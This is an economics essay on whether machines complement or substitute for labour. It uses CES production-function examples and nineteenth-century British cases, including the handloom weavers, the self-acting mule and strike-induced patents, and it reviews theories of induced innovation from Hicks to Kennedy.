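# Automation as a long-run substitute for labour: why machines that need workers today can replace them later

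## What makes machines and workers complements or substitutes

Automation is a change in technology that lets machines perform tasks that only people performed before. A task is any unit of work needed to make a product. Economists study automation as part of an older subject, the relation between labour and capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, defines capital as "everything productive besides labor", which includes a barber's scissors as well as a factory's machinery. Machines and workers usually produce things together, but they also compete, since a firm facing high wages can buy equipment that needs fewer people. The balance between the two affects how many jobs there are, what they pay, and the labour share, which is the fraction of income paid for work rather than as a return on capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and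 Kausik, 2026) reports official figures showing that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall to attribute to technology and how much to trade, weaker unions, market power or demographic change.

Factories seem to offer evidence that machines and workers are complements, and also that they are substitutes. When a factory's workers walk out, output can fall to nothing within hours, although every machine still works. But the owners may later rebuild the same plant to run with a small fraction of the old crew. The walkout therefore seems to be evidence, at most, that the old machines needed that many workers.

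A firm's equipment and organisation of work are fixed in the short run, but it can replace both in the long run. Silva's *The Labour Demand Model*, a teaching text from the University of Barcelona, treats this as a difference in what the firm chooses. In the short run, the firm has already paid for its capital and chooses only the number of workers. In the long run, it chooses capital and labour together, so its hiring responds more strongly to wages.

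### The elasticity of substitution

To get further than this takes a production function, an equation that gives the output obtainable from any amounts of capital and labour. The usual choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight on capital is α, which lies between 0 and 1. In some papers α is the weight on labour instead, so the definition is worth checking before comparing formulas. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

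The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms choose when the price of labour relative to capital changes by one per cent. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour, so σ is 2. If they had used only 5 per cent more, σ would be 0.5.

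Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, lists the special cases of the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ = 0, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like one loom and one weaver, and a second loom adds nothing without a second weaver. When σ = 1, the production function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and each input's share of income stays constant whatever the quantities. When σ is infinite, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, and output is a weighted sum of the two. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, put most estimates for real economies between 0.5 and 1, though some are higher.

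The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held constant. In a competitive labour market, employers pay a wage equal to labour's marginal product, which in the CES function is (1−α)(Y/L)^(1/σ).

### A strike in the equation

Suppose α = 0.35 and K and L both start at 1. Output is then 1 for every value of σ, and labour's marginal product and its share of income are both 0.65. Now suppose workers leave while the capital stays fixed.

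With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation reduces to Y = 1/(0.35/K + 0.65/L). As L shrinks towards zero, 0.65/L grows without limit, so output falls to zero. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and the equation reduces to Y = (0.35√K + 0.65√L)². Setting L to zero leaves output of 0.35²K, or about 0.12K.

| Labour still at work | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
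| 90% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

If a tenth of the workforce stops working, output is the same to two decimal places in all three economies, because the effect of a small change depends only on the marginal product of labour, which starts at 0.65 in every column. The differences in output are still modest when half the workers are gone, and become large only when nearly all of them are.

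People who argue from strikes have the bottom row in mind, but a complete stoppage could at most rule out a σ above 1. Output of zero is equally consistent with σ = 0.5, σ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Nor does it show that labour deserves the credit for everything produced. Removing all the capital and keeping the workers also reduces output to zero at σ = 0.5 (at σ = 2 it is about 0.42), so the same reasoning would credit capital with the whole product too.

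In *Natural Value* (1889), the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser rejected the claim that without labour nothing would bear fruit, so the entire return belongs to labour. He also corrected a colleague, Carl Menger, who had proposed valuing any input by what its owner would lose without it. Wieser supposed three inputs that together make a product worth 10, and that would add 3 each if the owner moved them to other uses. An owner who loses one input loses the product worth 10 but recovers 6 by moving the other two, so the net loss is 4. The same is true of each input, so Menger's test values the three at 12 in total, although they can make only 10.

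Wieser's remedy was to separate an input's "contribution", which adds up correctly across inputs, from the larger amount that depends on its co-operation with the rest. He added that the gap between the two widens as more of the input is lost. The CES example shows the same pattern. At σ = 0.5, losing a tenth of the workforce reduces output by 6.7%, while those workers earned 6.5% of it. Losing the whole workforce reduces output by 100%, while workers earned 65% of it.

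He still saw a use for the larger figure. Where a loss might be widespread, he wrote, adding up individual contributions understates the damage, and a government ought to look at production as a whole. The dispute over the 2024 US dock strike was roughly about this kind of loss. Noahpinion, in *make work is not the future of work*, quotes the dockworkers' side as saying that a shutdown makes people "realize how important our jobs are", and then asks whether 50,000 people should be able to do such damage. The cost of a shutdown is the right number for that argument, but it doesn't measure what one more docker adds to trade, or what a port with different cranes would need.

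### Two meanings of "complement"

In 2014 the economist David Autor argued that machinery complements construction workers, and remarked that "a construction site without construction workers produces nothing". Brad DeLong objected the following year in Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*. He wrote that two inputs are complements only if more of one raises the *marginal* product of the other. The fact that a site produces nothing without workers does not show this. Nor does the fact that a worker with an excavator moves more earth per day, because output per worker is the average product.

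Economists call inputs that meet DeLong's definition q-complements. The condition is very weak. Rearranging Hamermesh's formula for σ shows that an extra unit of capital raises labour's marginal product by the marginal product of labour times the marginal product of capital, divided by σY. Every term is positive, so with two inputs and constant returns, more capital raises the wage for any finite σ, including values at which most people would call the machines substitutes for workers.

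Capital and labour are gross complements when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, and gross substitutes when it is above 1. If capital's share of income is s, one per cent more capital raises output by s per cent and, by a formula in Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper, raises the wage by s/σ per cent. When σ is below 1, the wage grows faster than output, so labour's share of income rises. When σ is above 1, the wage still grows, but more slowly than output, so labour's share falls.

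In the strike example, doubling the capital at σ = 0.5 raises the wage from 0.65 to about 0.96 and labour's share from 65 to 79 per cent. At σ = 2, it raises the wage only to 0.74 and lowers labour's share to 57 per cent. Trammell's essay illustrates the low-σ case with hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to hold them, while the hands gain value. Moll's *About John Hicks* credits the rule about shares to the British economist John Hicks. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives its conditions as two inputs, constant returns and firms that minimise costs.

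DeLong defined complements by the marginal product, then offered a graph of the falling US labour share as a first sign that labour had become a substitute for computers. His definition was sound, but the graph is evidence for the other meaning, because labour's share can fall while its marginal product rises, as the doubling of capital at σ = 2 shows.

The result that more capital always raises the wage depends heavily on there being only two inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses three: workers, AI capital and ordinary physical capital. Workers and AI capital combine into a bundle, with elasticity σ between them, and the bundle is then combined with physical capital. More AI lowers labour's share when σ is above 1, as in the two-input case, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above about 3.03, which is 1 divided by the weight on physical capital. Extra AI makes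 the bundle abundant relative to buildings and equipment, which lowers the marginal product of both AI and workers. If AI and workers are close enough substitutes, this effect outweighs the benefit to workers of having more AI to work with. When σ is between 1 and 3.03, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share, so AI can accurately be called either a complement or a substitute, depending on whether the term refers to wages or to labour's share.

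### More machines, or machines that do more

The analysis so far has varied the inputs while keeping the production function fixed, as when a mill buys a second loom of the same type. If the mill instead buys a loom that does something the weaver used to do, the production function itself changes, and σ is a poor guide to the effect on workers.

Acemoglu (2024) states in *Capital and Wages* that a larger capital stock never lowers the wage if technology is held constant. But more capital can also prompt firms to automate. If that response is strong and automation lowers wages, its effect can outweigh the ordinary gain from having more equipment, and wages fall. The traditional view that saving and investment are good for wages is therefore guaranteed to hold only when investment adds more of the same equipment.

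Acemoglu and Restrepo represent automation as a change in the weights of the CES function, because machines take over a wider range of tasks. If α rises from 0.35 to 0.45 in the strike example, with K and L still at 1, labour's share falls from 65 to 55 per cent at every value of σ. The wage also falls, from 0.65 to 0.55, because output has not changed. By contrast, raising the productivity of machines in tasks they already perform works like adding more machines of the old kind, so its effect on labour's share depends on σ and, with two inputs, the wage rises.

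The elasticity of substitution between AI capital and workers determines how cheaper or more plentiful AI changes labour's share of income while the division of tasks stays fixed, but not what happens when AI takes over a task. Some current work on AI conflates the two. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, treats this elasticity as deciding "whether automation displaces or complements workers", and cites Acemoglu and Restrepo in support. But their own *Modeling Automation* criticises inferring automation's effect on labour's share from the elasticity.

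Automation can lower labour's share of income without lowering wages. If the example has four units of capital instead of one, with σ = 0.5, the same rise in α from 0.35 to 0.45 reduces labour's share from 88 to 83 per cent but raises the wage from about 1.20 to 1.25. Capital is abundant in this case, so giving it more weight raises output by enough to offset labour's smaller share. Autor and Kausik think rich countries are in this position. They estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied, and that its decline accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

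I would not lean hard on those magnitudes.

These results depend on the size of the number for capital (K), measured in money, relative to the number for labour (L), measured in hours. In the example, a higher α raises output only when K is the larger number, and changing the units can be enough to make it larger. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They note that if the labour share fell because firms gained market power, wages would fall too.

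Automation also makes it harder to estimate σ from historical data. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that automation raises the return on capital and so encourages investment. A country can therefore have years of heavy investment and a falling labour share while σ stays below 1, and anyone looking only at those two trends would wrongly conclude that it was above 1.

### What a strike measures

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall considered a strike by plasterers. House building slows, the price of new houses rises a little, and builders bid against one another for the few plasterers still available. Marshall asked when such a group could raise its pay a lot. It helps if builders have no good substitute for plasterers, if buyers will pay more rather than go without a house, and if the other building trades will accept less pay rather than stand idle.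 It also helps if plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, because then even a 50 per cent rise in those wages hardly affects the price. A group that earns a tiny share of income can therefore have the most bargaining power in a stoppage.

Marshall warned that the case was an exception to his usual practice because it concerned a period too short for supply to adjust fully. Given a chance, people find ways to do without plaster, bring in outsiders who can do the job tolerably well, or decide they want less plaster work in their houses. Marshall wrote that the power of the indispensable trade "is tempered by the principle of substitution".

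The contrast is sharper for factory equipment, because many machines need a fixed crew once built, even if the firm could have chosen a different design beforehand (economists call this putty-clay). With such machines σ is close to zero in the short run, and a walkout stops the plant. The output of 0.12 in the table is for a firm that has had time to arrange its capital to work without labour, so it does not apply at the start of a strike.

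A strike therefore measures how much production depends on labour with the equipment now in place. It cannot measure σ over a period long enough to replace that equipment, or α once the replacement is running. If the owners rebuild until α is 0.95, with σ still at 0.5 and K and L still at 1, labour will receive 5 per cent of income. If half the workers then left for good, output would drop by only about 5 per cent. If all of them walked out, output would still drop to zero.

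## Machines and strikes in nineteenth-century Britain

In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He took this back in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). He now thought that replacing people with machines was often very harmful to workers, and that workers who believed this were not simply prejudiced. By then, spinning machines had ruined most hand spinners, and power looms were beginning to compete with hand weavers. Within a few years, mill owners asked an engineer for a machine that could replace striking spinners.

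### Ricardo's capitalist

Ricardo argued from a numerical example in which a capitalist owns £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities, which he uses to pay the workers for a year. In an ordinary year they produce necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit, a return of 10 per cent, and keeps £13,000 to pay the workers next year.

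Now suppose he has half the workers spend a year building a machine while the other half produce necessities, and each half's output is worth £7,500. With the buildings, he has £22,000, so after taking his usual £2,000 he is as rich as before. But only £5,500 of what remains is in a form that can pay workers, so the wage bill falls from £13,000 to £5,500 and well over half the workers lose their jobs. From then on the business has to produce only £7,500 a year to cover wages and profit.

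Ricardo said he had been wrong to assume that total income rises whenever profits and rents rise. In his example, total output halves while the capitalist's profit stays at £2,000. Ricardo argued that the capitalist still has a reason to use the machine, because it makes goods cheaper and the same £2,000 buys more.

The example is not quite about automation, because the workers lose their jobs when half a year's output goes into a machine instead of food, and what the machine does hardly matters. At the old rate of output, £5,500 of labour would have produced about £6,350 of goods, so the machine has to add only about £1,150 a year. A second case in the chapter is closer to automation. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he would get a bigger crop by feeding horses the food that now supports fifty of the men, so he buys horses to do their work. Unless his income rises enough to employ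 the men as well, they have to look for work in manufacturing or as servants.

Ricardo still did not oppose machinery. His example assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought that in practice machines arrive gradually and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings rather than by cutting the wage fund. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, and new savings eventually employ more people, although he expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital. He also wrote that "Machinery and labour are in constant competition", and that employers often can't use a machine profitably until wages rise. England therefore had more reason to use machines than America, because its food was expensive and wages had to cover it. In 1932 John Hicks developed a similar idea into a theory of invention.

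Ricardo also warned that a country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad. He argued that capital invested at home would always employ somebody, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". But Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote a letter of June 1821 in which he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour.

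### The handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson think the cotton weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. The economist John Barton had put much the same argument to him in 1817, and he had rejected it, so they look for the cause in events rather than in his reading. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on the Poor Laws, which dealt with relief for the destitute. That August the authorities violently broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, the Peterloo Massacre, and many of the grievances behind it were the weavers'. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has identified when he changed his mind.

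Weavers had earlier done very well out of spinning machines. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's mule reduced this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and mules partly powered by water or steam reduced it to about 300 by 1795. According to Allen's *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (2016), the earnings of women who spun at home fell from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence by 1795, and most of these women lived in the countryside and had no other work available.

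But the cheap yarn still needed weaving, and weavers still worked by hand at home. Weaving became a bottleneck task, one that limits total output because the other tasks can't make up for a shortage of it. In 1770 Lancashire's weavers earned less than its building or farm labourers. By the 1790s their earnings had shot up, in what historians call the golden age of the handloom weaver. The trade went on to employ about 250,000 people, or a tenth of the adult male workforce. In the terms of the previous section, capital in spinning complemented labour in weaving.

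Acemoglu and Johnson collect figures for what happened next. Earnings are in old pence, with 240 to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| 1830–34 | 250,000 | 75 | 100,000 |

By the 1830s, the table can fairly be read as showing the power loom destroying the handloom weavers' trade. In the mid-1820s a power loom could do up to seven and a half times the work of a handloom. At that rate, 100,000 power looms would have produced about three-quarters of the cloth.

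The power loom is harder to blame for the fall in weavers' earnings before 1820. Earnings had already fallen by almost 60 per cent when power looms were only about 6 per cent of all looms. Even if each power loom did the work of three handlooms, they would have done only about 15 per cent of the weaving. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes a strike by 10,000 weavers in 1813 and says that machinery could not explain their distress because the power loom was still at an early stage of development.

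A better explanation for the early fall in wages is that weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so high pay drew in tens of thousands of new weavers. If Ricardo was reacting to the weavers' situation in 1819, he was probably seeing mostly the effects of overcrowding in the trade.

High pay also attracted inventors. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, had seen clockwork figures that imitated human movements, and he reasoned that if a mechanical woman could play the harpsichord, a machine could weave. He patented a power loom in 1785 and spent decades and his fortune on it, and other inventors took up the problem. Allen dates the power loom's first serious challenge to the handloom to the 1820s. In a later article, he argues that weavers' wages relative to the cost of machinery drove inventors to perfect the loom. This explains why they began better than it explains when they succeeded,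 since weavers were no longer well paid by the 1820s. Their low pay would have made a mediocre power loom less profitable, helping to keep the handloom in use.

Allen makes a similar argument about spinning. He estimates that early machines would have returned a few per cent a year at seventeenth-century wages and 20 to 35 per cent at eighteenth-century wages. Humphries and Schneider dispute this, finding no trend in their data on spinners' wages that would have encouraged mechanisation.

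A different machine, not the spinning mule, became a substitute for weavers, and it took about forty years to develop. During those years an observer could have correctly said that mechanising cotton was good for weavers, because their employment was rising. A strike by weavers in 1795, however damaging, could not have shown whether a machine would be able to weave in 1830.

Handloom weavers were slow to leave the trade. Their number barely changed between 1820 and 1834, although a parliamentary committee reported that a week's pay bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Some weavers disliked factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson think the lack of other jobs mattered more. Cotton factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, and mill owners often gave these jobs to women. By 1840, building labourers in Lancashire earned three times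 as much as handloom weavers.

The gains eventually spread to workers. Allen finds that the average real wage in Britain did not discernibly rise between 1770 and 1830, but grew from about 1840. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* gives a similar date for cotton workers, whose living standards improved only in the 1840s when handloom weavers are included. Machines had much less of an advantage where wages stayed low, and hand weavers in India and the Middle East were still competing with factories at the end of the century.

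### The self-acting mule

The weavers worked at home and had little power to stop a factory. Mule spinners were in a much stronger position. A mule carried several hundred spindles on a wheeled carriage. The engine drove the carriage outwards, which stretched and twisted the cotton into yarn. The spinner then took over. He briefly reversed the spindles to free the yarn coiled around their tips, lowered a guide wire over the threads, and pushed the heavy carriage back while he turned the spindles to wind the yarn on. The package of yarn on each spindle changed shape as it grew, so he had to keep adjusting the winding speed. The threads snapped if he wound too fast and tangled if he wound too slowly.

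Spinners needed strength and years of practice for this. They were nearly always men, and they hired and paid their own assistants, the piecers, who joined broken threads. When the spinners struck, the piecers had no work, and soon neither did the people who prepared the cotton. The spinners were in a similar position to Marshall's plasterers, who had a lot of bargaining power because they accounted for only a small share of the cost of a house.

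Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, and strikes followed in the spinning districts east of Manchester. A group of mill owners asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine maker, for a mule that could work without a spinner. He refused at first, but they came back. Roberts patented a self-acting mule in 1825, but he did not solve the problem of winding until his second patent, in 1830. The new design used a pivoting arm, the quadrant, to vary the speed of the spindles as the carriage ran in. By then the strikes of 1824 were long over, and Manchester's fine spinners had lost another strike, which lasted about six months in 1829.

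The self-actor took over the reversing, the guide wire, the winding and the push. A man called the minder still had to start each new set of yarn packages, adjust the quadrant as they filled, keep the machine in order, watch for faults, and supervise the piecers, who rejoined the threads that still broke.

Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, plot the wages of hand-mule spinners and find no increase before Roberts's invention, which makes its timing hard to explain by wages alone. Owners already had a reason to want such a machine because spinners were well paid, but the new factor in 1824 was the threat of stoppages. Hand-mule spinners' pay fell after 1825, and the new jobs on self-actors paid less than hand-mule spinning.

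### Machines as weapons

In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage warned workers that strikes could lead employers to replace them with machines. In one of his cases, skilled men who welded gun barrels by hand struck for higher pay when their employer had a large order to fill. A patented method of welding barrels with rollers had existed for some years, but hand labour was cheap enough that the employer had never made it work. During the strike he tried again and succeeded, and Babbage expected that hardly anyone would weld barrels by hand in future.

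In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, wrote that the aim of every improvement in machinery was "to supersede human labour altogether, or to diminish its cost", by employing women and children instead of men, or ordinary labourers instead of craftsmen. His main example was the self-acting mule, which workers, he reported, called the Iron Man. He took it as proof that owners who used science could always make unruly workers obedient.

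Karl Marx hated Ure's politics but accepted much of his evidence. In a passage that Aurich and Dittmar quote, he wrote that "strikes have regularly given rise to the invention and application of new machines". In *Capital* (1867) he suggested that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm employers against workers' revolts. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, argues that readers who take Marx for a technological determinist, someone who thinks machines drive history, have missed this. In Marx's account of the coming of large-scale machinery, social relations shaped the technology.

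Marx took the story of the self-actor largely from Ure, so his agreement with Ure adds little evidence. Ure also had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted to persuade workers that striking was futile.

Kristine Bruland's "Industrial conflict as a source of technical innovation" (1982) examines three textile machines: the self-acting mule, the cylinder printing machine and the wool-combing machine. The cylinder printing machine printed patterns on cotton cloth with engraved rollers, replacing craftsmen who stamped them on with wooden blocks. The wool-combing machine replaced men who straightened long wool fibres with heated combs. In each trade, a small, organised group of skilled men controlled a step that the rest of the industry depended on. Bruland argued that conflict with these groups led employers to look for machines that would end the men's control of that step.

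### The minders keep their place

The self-actor did little to break the spinners' power in Lancashire, if that was its purpose. In a 1979 article on industrial relations and the self-acting mule, William Lazonick found that the minders kept much of the position that Ure and Marx thought they had lost. Adult men still ran the machines, and they recruited the piecers who worked under them and paid them out of their own earnings. Beatrice and Sidney Webb, historians of the labour movement, judged that the spinners' unions before 1850 were short-lived and had limited influence. By the late nineteenth century the minders had one of the strongest craft unions in Britain and negotiated detailed lists of piece rates with employers.

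Lazonick's explanation is that winding skill was only part of what a spinner provided. Mill owners also relied on him to recruit the piecers and keep them working, which the self-actor could not do. An owner who dismissed the minder would have had to pay for other supervision. Lancashire also had a great many competing firms, so a firm that started a long dispute with its minders risked losing orders to its neighbours while its mules stood idle.

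The machine also spread slowly. Mills that made coarse yarn adopted it in the 1830s and 1840s, but some spinners of fine yarn kept hand mules into the 1870s and later. The early self-actors were expensive and worked less well on delicate thread. Owners could instead lengthen their hand mules, which was cheaper and let each spinner work more spindles. Hand-mule wages had also fallen after 1825, which made the old machines cheaper to run and, as in weaving, kept them in use longer.

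Lazonick's evidence contradicts Ure's claim about the self-actor's effect, but not Bruland's account of why owners wanted the machine, since they could have wanted that effect and failed to get it. The self-actor automated the hardest part of the spinner's work, but a strike by minders could still stop a mill. The ring frame, a different type of spinning machine that mostly women operated, eventually replaced the minders in Lancashire. Mills there did not abandon the mule until well into the twentieth century.

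### Cause or timing

Most of the ideas behind these machines were older than the disputes that made them famous. Inventors had been trying to build self-acting mules since the 1790s, and William Eaton patented one in 1818, six years before the mill owners went to Roberts. Thomas Bell patented cylinder printing in 1783. Cartwright, the inventor of the power loom, had a wool-combing machine by about 1790. Yet after hand combers lost a long strike in Bradford in 1825, their trade lasted about another twenty years because no machine was good enough to replace them.

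In these cases the idea for the machine came before the strike, but a strike could persuade employers to put money and a good engineer into an idea that had been failing for years, as with Roberts's self-actor, or to get a neglected patent working, as with the gun barrels Babbage describes. Even if strikes changed only the timing, that may have mattered a lot to workers. If the self-actor had arrived in 1860 instead of 1830, spinners with the old skill would have had thirty more years of work. But if mill owners would have wanted the machine anyway, a more peaceful union could only have delayed it.

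Individual stories can't show how often new machines followed strikes, because writers remember the strikes where this happened and forget the rest. Aurich and Dittmar counted strike reports in *The Times* from 1790 to 1850 and compared them with patents in the same industry and year. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 per cent more patents across all industries and 2.3 per cent more in textiles. The link in textiles became much stronger after Parliament legalised unions in 1824, with each report associated with a further 7.6 per cent more patents. Allowing for wages and output made almost no difference. Patents rose in the years when strikes happened and not beforehand, which counts against the idea that workers were striking over new inventions.

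A year is little time to invent a machine from scratch, so a patent in the same year as a strike is more likely to come from someone who finished or registered a machine that was already partly built. The quality of the patents also suggests this. After 1824, strikes were associated with more textile patents in the top quarter by quality, but not with more in the top 5 per cent, so they seem to have encouraged useful improvements more than major breakthroughs.

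Strikes also seem to have affected which workers the machines suited. After 1824, textile patents shifted towards jobs in which workers had not previously organised, and the pay of low-skilled and female factory workers rose relative to that of skilled men. Many of the new machines still needed workers, but from a different group that employers expected to be less likely to strike.

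## Theories of wages, invention and fixed equipment, 1932 to 1969

Ricardo, Babbage and Marx all thought that expensive or rebellious labour drove employers to machinery. They did not clearly distinguish buying a machine already on sale from paying for a new invention, and they said little about how long either takes. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, economists developed theories of both.

### Hicks on induced invention

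Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, described what happens when capital becomes cheap relative to labour. Goods that take a lot of capital to make become cheaper, so people buy more of them. Firms adopt known methods that were unprofitable at the old prices. Inventors also look for new methods that use less labour, because a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". Economists now call this effect on invention induced innovation.

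In *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, Flatau (2020) credits Hicks's book with introducing the elasticity of substitution, σ, and with an economic analysis of strikes. Hicks later rejected the book, and Flatau thinks he was too hard on himself.

Hicks called an invention labour-saving if it raises the marginal product of capital by a larger proportion than the marginal product of labour. Such an invention lowers labour's share of income but need not lower the wage. Most inventions seemed to him to be labour-saving, which he found odd. He attributed this to the growth of capital in Europe, which had outpaced the labour force for centuries. Labour therefore became steadily more expensive relative to capital, which gave inventors a reason to save it. Even if other inventions, which he called autonomous, were evenly divided between saving labour and saving capital, inventions as a whole would still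 tend to save labour. He preferred this simpler explanation to two others. Labour-saving inventions might have attracted more notice because they caused more trouble, or the science of the previous two centuries might have happened to favour machinery, although wireless also came out of physics and saved capital.

His starting observation is hard to check, because classifying an invention requires knowing how it changed the two marginal products at a given ratio of capital to labour. *Induced Bias of Invention and the Theory of Distributive Shares* (2011) points out that nobody can observe this accurately.

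Hicks also asked when an induced invention would hurt workers. Suppose capital has grown, wages have risen, and an engineer designs a labour-saving machine that would have lost money at the old wage. The machine only helps firms adjust to the new prices, and Hicks was certain that workers as a whole would still have more income than before capital grew. But the engineer might instead design a machine that would have been profitable even at the old wage, if anyone had thought of it. Hicks considered this the only kind of invention that was really dangerous to wages. He expected it mainly in industries that had long kept their old methods, and in 1932 he did not think many of those were left.

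In this scheme, σ includes inventions that are profitable only at the new prices. Hicks's elasticity is therefore broader than the one in the CES function, which takes technology as given. He used it to interpret British figures in which property's share of home-produced income fell from about 34 per cent in 1880 to 31 per cent in 1913. Since capital had probably grown faster than labour, he concluded that σ had been rather less than 1. But property's share must have been much smaller in the Middle Ages, so he thought σ had been above 1 in some earlier period. The second inference is weak because automation can raise capital's share even when σ is below 1, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out.

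### Salter's objection and Kennedy's answer

The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter attacked the idea of induced invention in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). *Cost share-induced technological change and Kaldor's stylized facts* (Kemp-Benedict, 2019) summarises his argument that an employer who wants to reduce total cost should not care whether the saving comes from labour or capital. Higher wages give the employer more reason to welcome any saving, but no particular reason to look for it in labour. According to *Neutral Technical Progress and the Measure of Value* (Nukulkit, 2018), Salter instead explained the spread of labour-saving methods by progress in making machines, which had lowered their price, so firms bought more of them and hired fewer people.

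Salter was right that a dollar saved on labour is worth the same as a dollar saved on capital, but the improvements engineers choose between may save different amounts. Suppose a machine needs a crew of ten, each paid $50,000 a year, and costs $300,000 a year to own. An engineer who finds a way to run it with 10 per cent fewer workers saves $50,000 a year, while one who makes the machine 10 per cent cheaper saves $30,000. If the two improvements are equally difficult, the first is the better use of an engineer's time because labour is the larger cost. At a wage of $60,000, it would save $60,000, and its advantage would be greater.

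In 1964 the economist Charles Kennedy made this into a theory. Let p be the percentage by which an innovation reduces the labour needed for a unit of output, and q the percentage by which it reduces the capital needed. If labour is a fraction λ of total cost and capital is a fraction γ, then

reduction in unit cost = λp + γq

The firm wants this to be as large as possible, but research can achieve only a limited amount in a year. Kennedy drew the achievable combinations as a curve, the innovation possibility frontier, along which more labour-saving means less capital-saving. The curve is concave, so each further point of p lowers q by more than the one before. The firm picks the combination at which one more point of p would lower q by λ/γ points.

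In the example, labour is 62.5 per cent of cost. Suppose a year's research can reduce both inputs by 3 per cent, or labour by 4 per cent and capital by 1.8 per cent. The balanced project reduces cost by 3 per cent and the labour-saving project by about 3.2 per cent, so the firm chooses the second. If wages and the price of capital stay the same, labour falls to about 62 per cent of cost after the first year, and it keeps falling as long as firms make the same choice. At about 55 per cent, the two projects become equally good. Below that, firms choose the balanced project, so p equals q and the shares stop changing.

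This is Kennedy's condition for constant shares, which requires labour-saving and capital-saving progress to be equally fast. The theory answers Salter without requiring wages to have risen, because firms favour saving labour whenever labour's share of cost is above the level at which the two rates match. But labour's long-run share depends on the shape of the frontier, which nobody has observed. If the second project had saved 2 per cent of capital instead of 1.8, labour's share would have kept falling to 50 per cent.

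Kennedy wanted his frontier to replace the production function altogether, but Paul Samuelson combined the two. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, reports that in the combined model the economy usually settles down to constant shares if σ is below 1. Innovation that makes each worker more productive acts like an increase in the number of workers, which lowers labour's share and so weakens the incentive to save more labour. If σ is above 1, the same innovation raises labour's share, so firms pursue it more, and the economy drifts towards an extreme. Solow found it depressing how hard it would be to get any evidence on these questions.

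Economists have also criticised the theory's foundations. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, objects that a firm should care about all its future profits, while Kennedy's firm considers only this year's reduction in cost. The economists of the 1960s could not easily fix this, because a competitive firm that could choose both its inputs and its technology would face increasing returns and want to grow without limit. Later models avoid the problem by having separate companies invent the machines and sell them at a monopoly price. Schlicht (2015) defends the older rule, showing that in equilibrium it gives the same answer as minimising the present value of costs. William Nordhaus made a more damaging criticism in 1973, which was that the frontier keeps its shape however much labour or capital past inventions have already saved, although real inventors presumably use up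 the easy savings first.

### Dear labour in America

In *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), the historian H. J. Habakkuk used wages to explain why American manufacturers adopted machinery sooner than British ones in several industries. American labour was expensive and hard to find, partly because workers could leave to take up farming. He thought this gave American employers a stronger reason to replace workers with machines. Ricardo had argued the opposite in 1821, that England had more reason to mechanise than America.

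Habakkuk's argument holds only if American labour was expensive relative to machines, not just relative to British labour. The economic historian Peter Temin pointed out in 1966 that American interest rates were also higher, which made machines expensive to own. More generally, Acemoglu (2010) argues in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that scarce labour encourages new technology if the technology lowers the marginal product of labour, but discourages it if the technology raises that product, because there are fewer workers for the invention to help. Habakkuk's account could therefore be right for machines that replace craftsmen but wrong for those that make craftsmen more productive.

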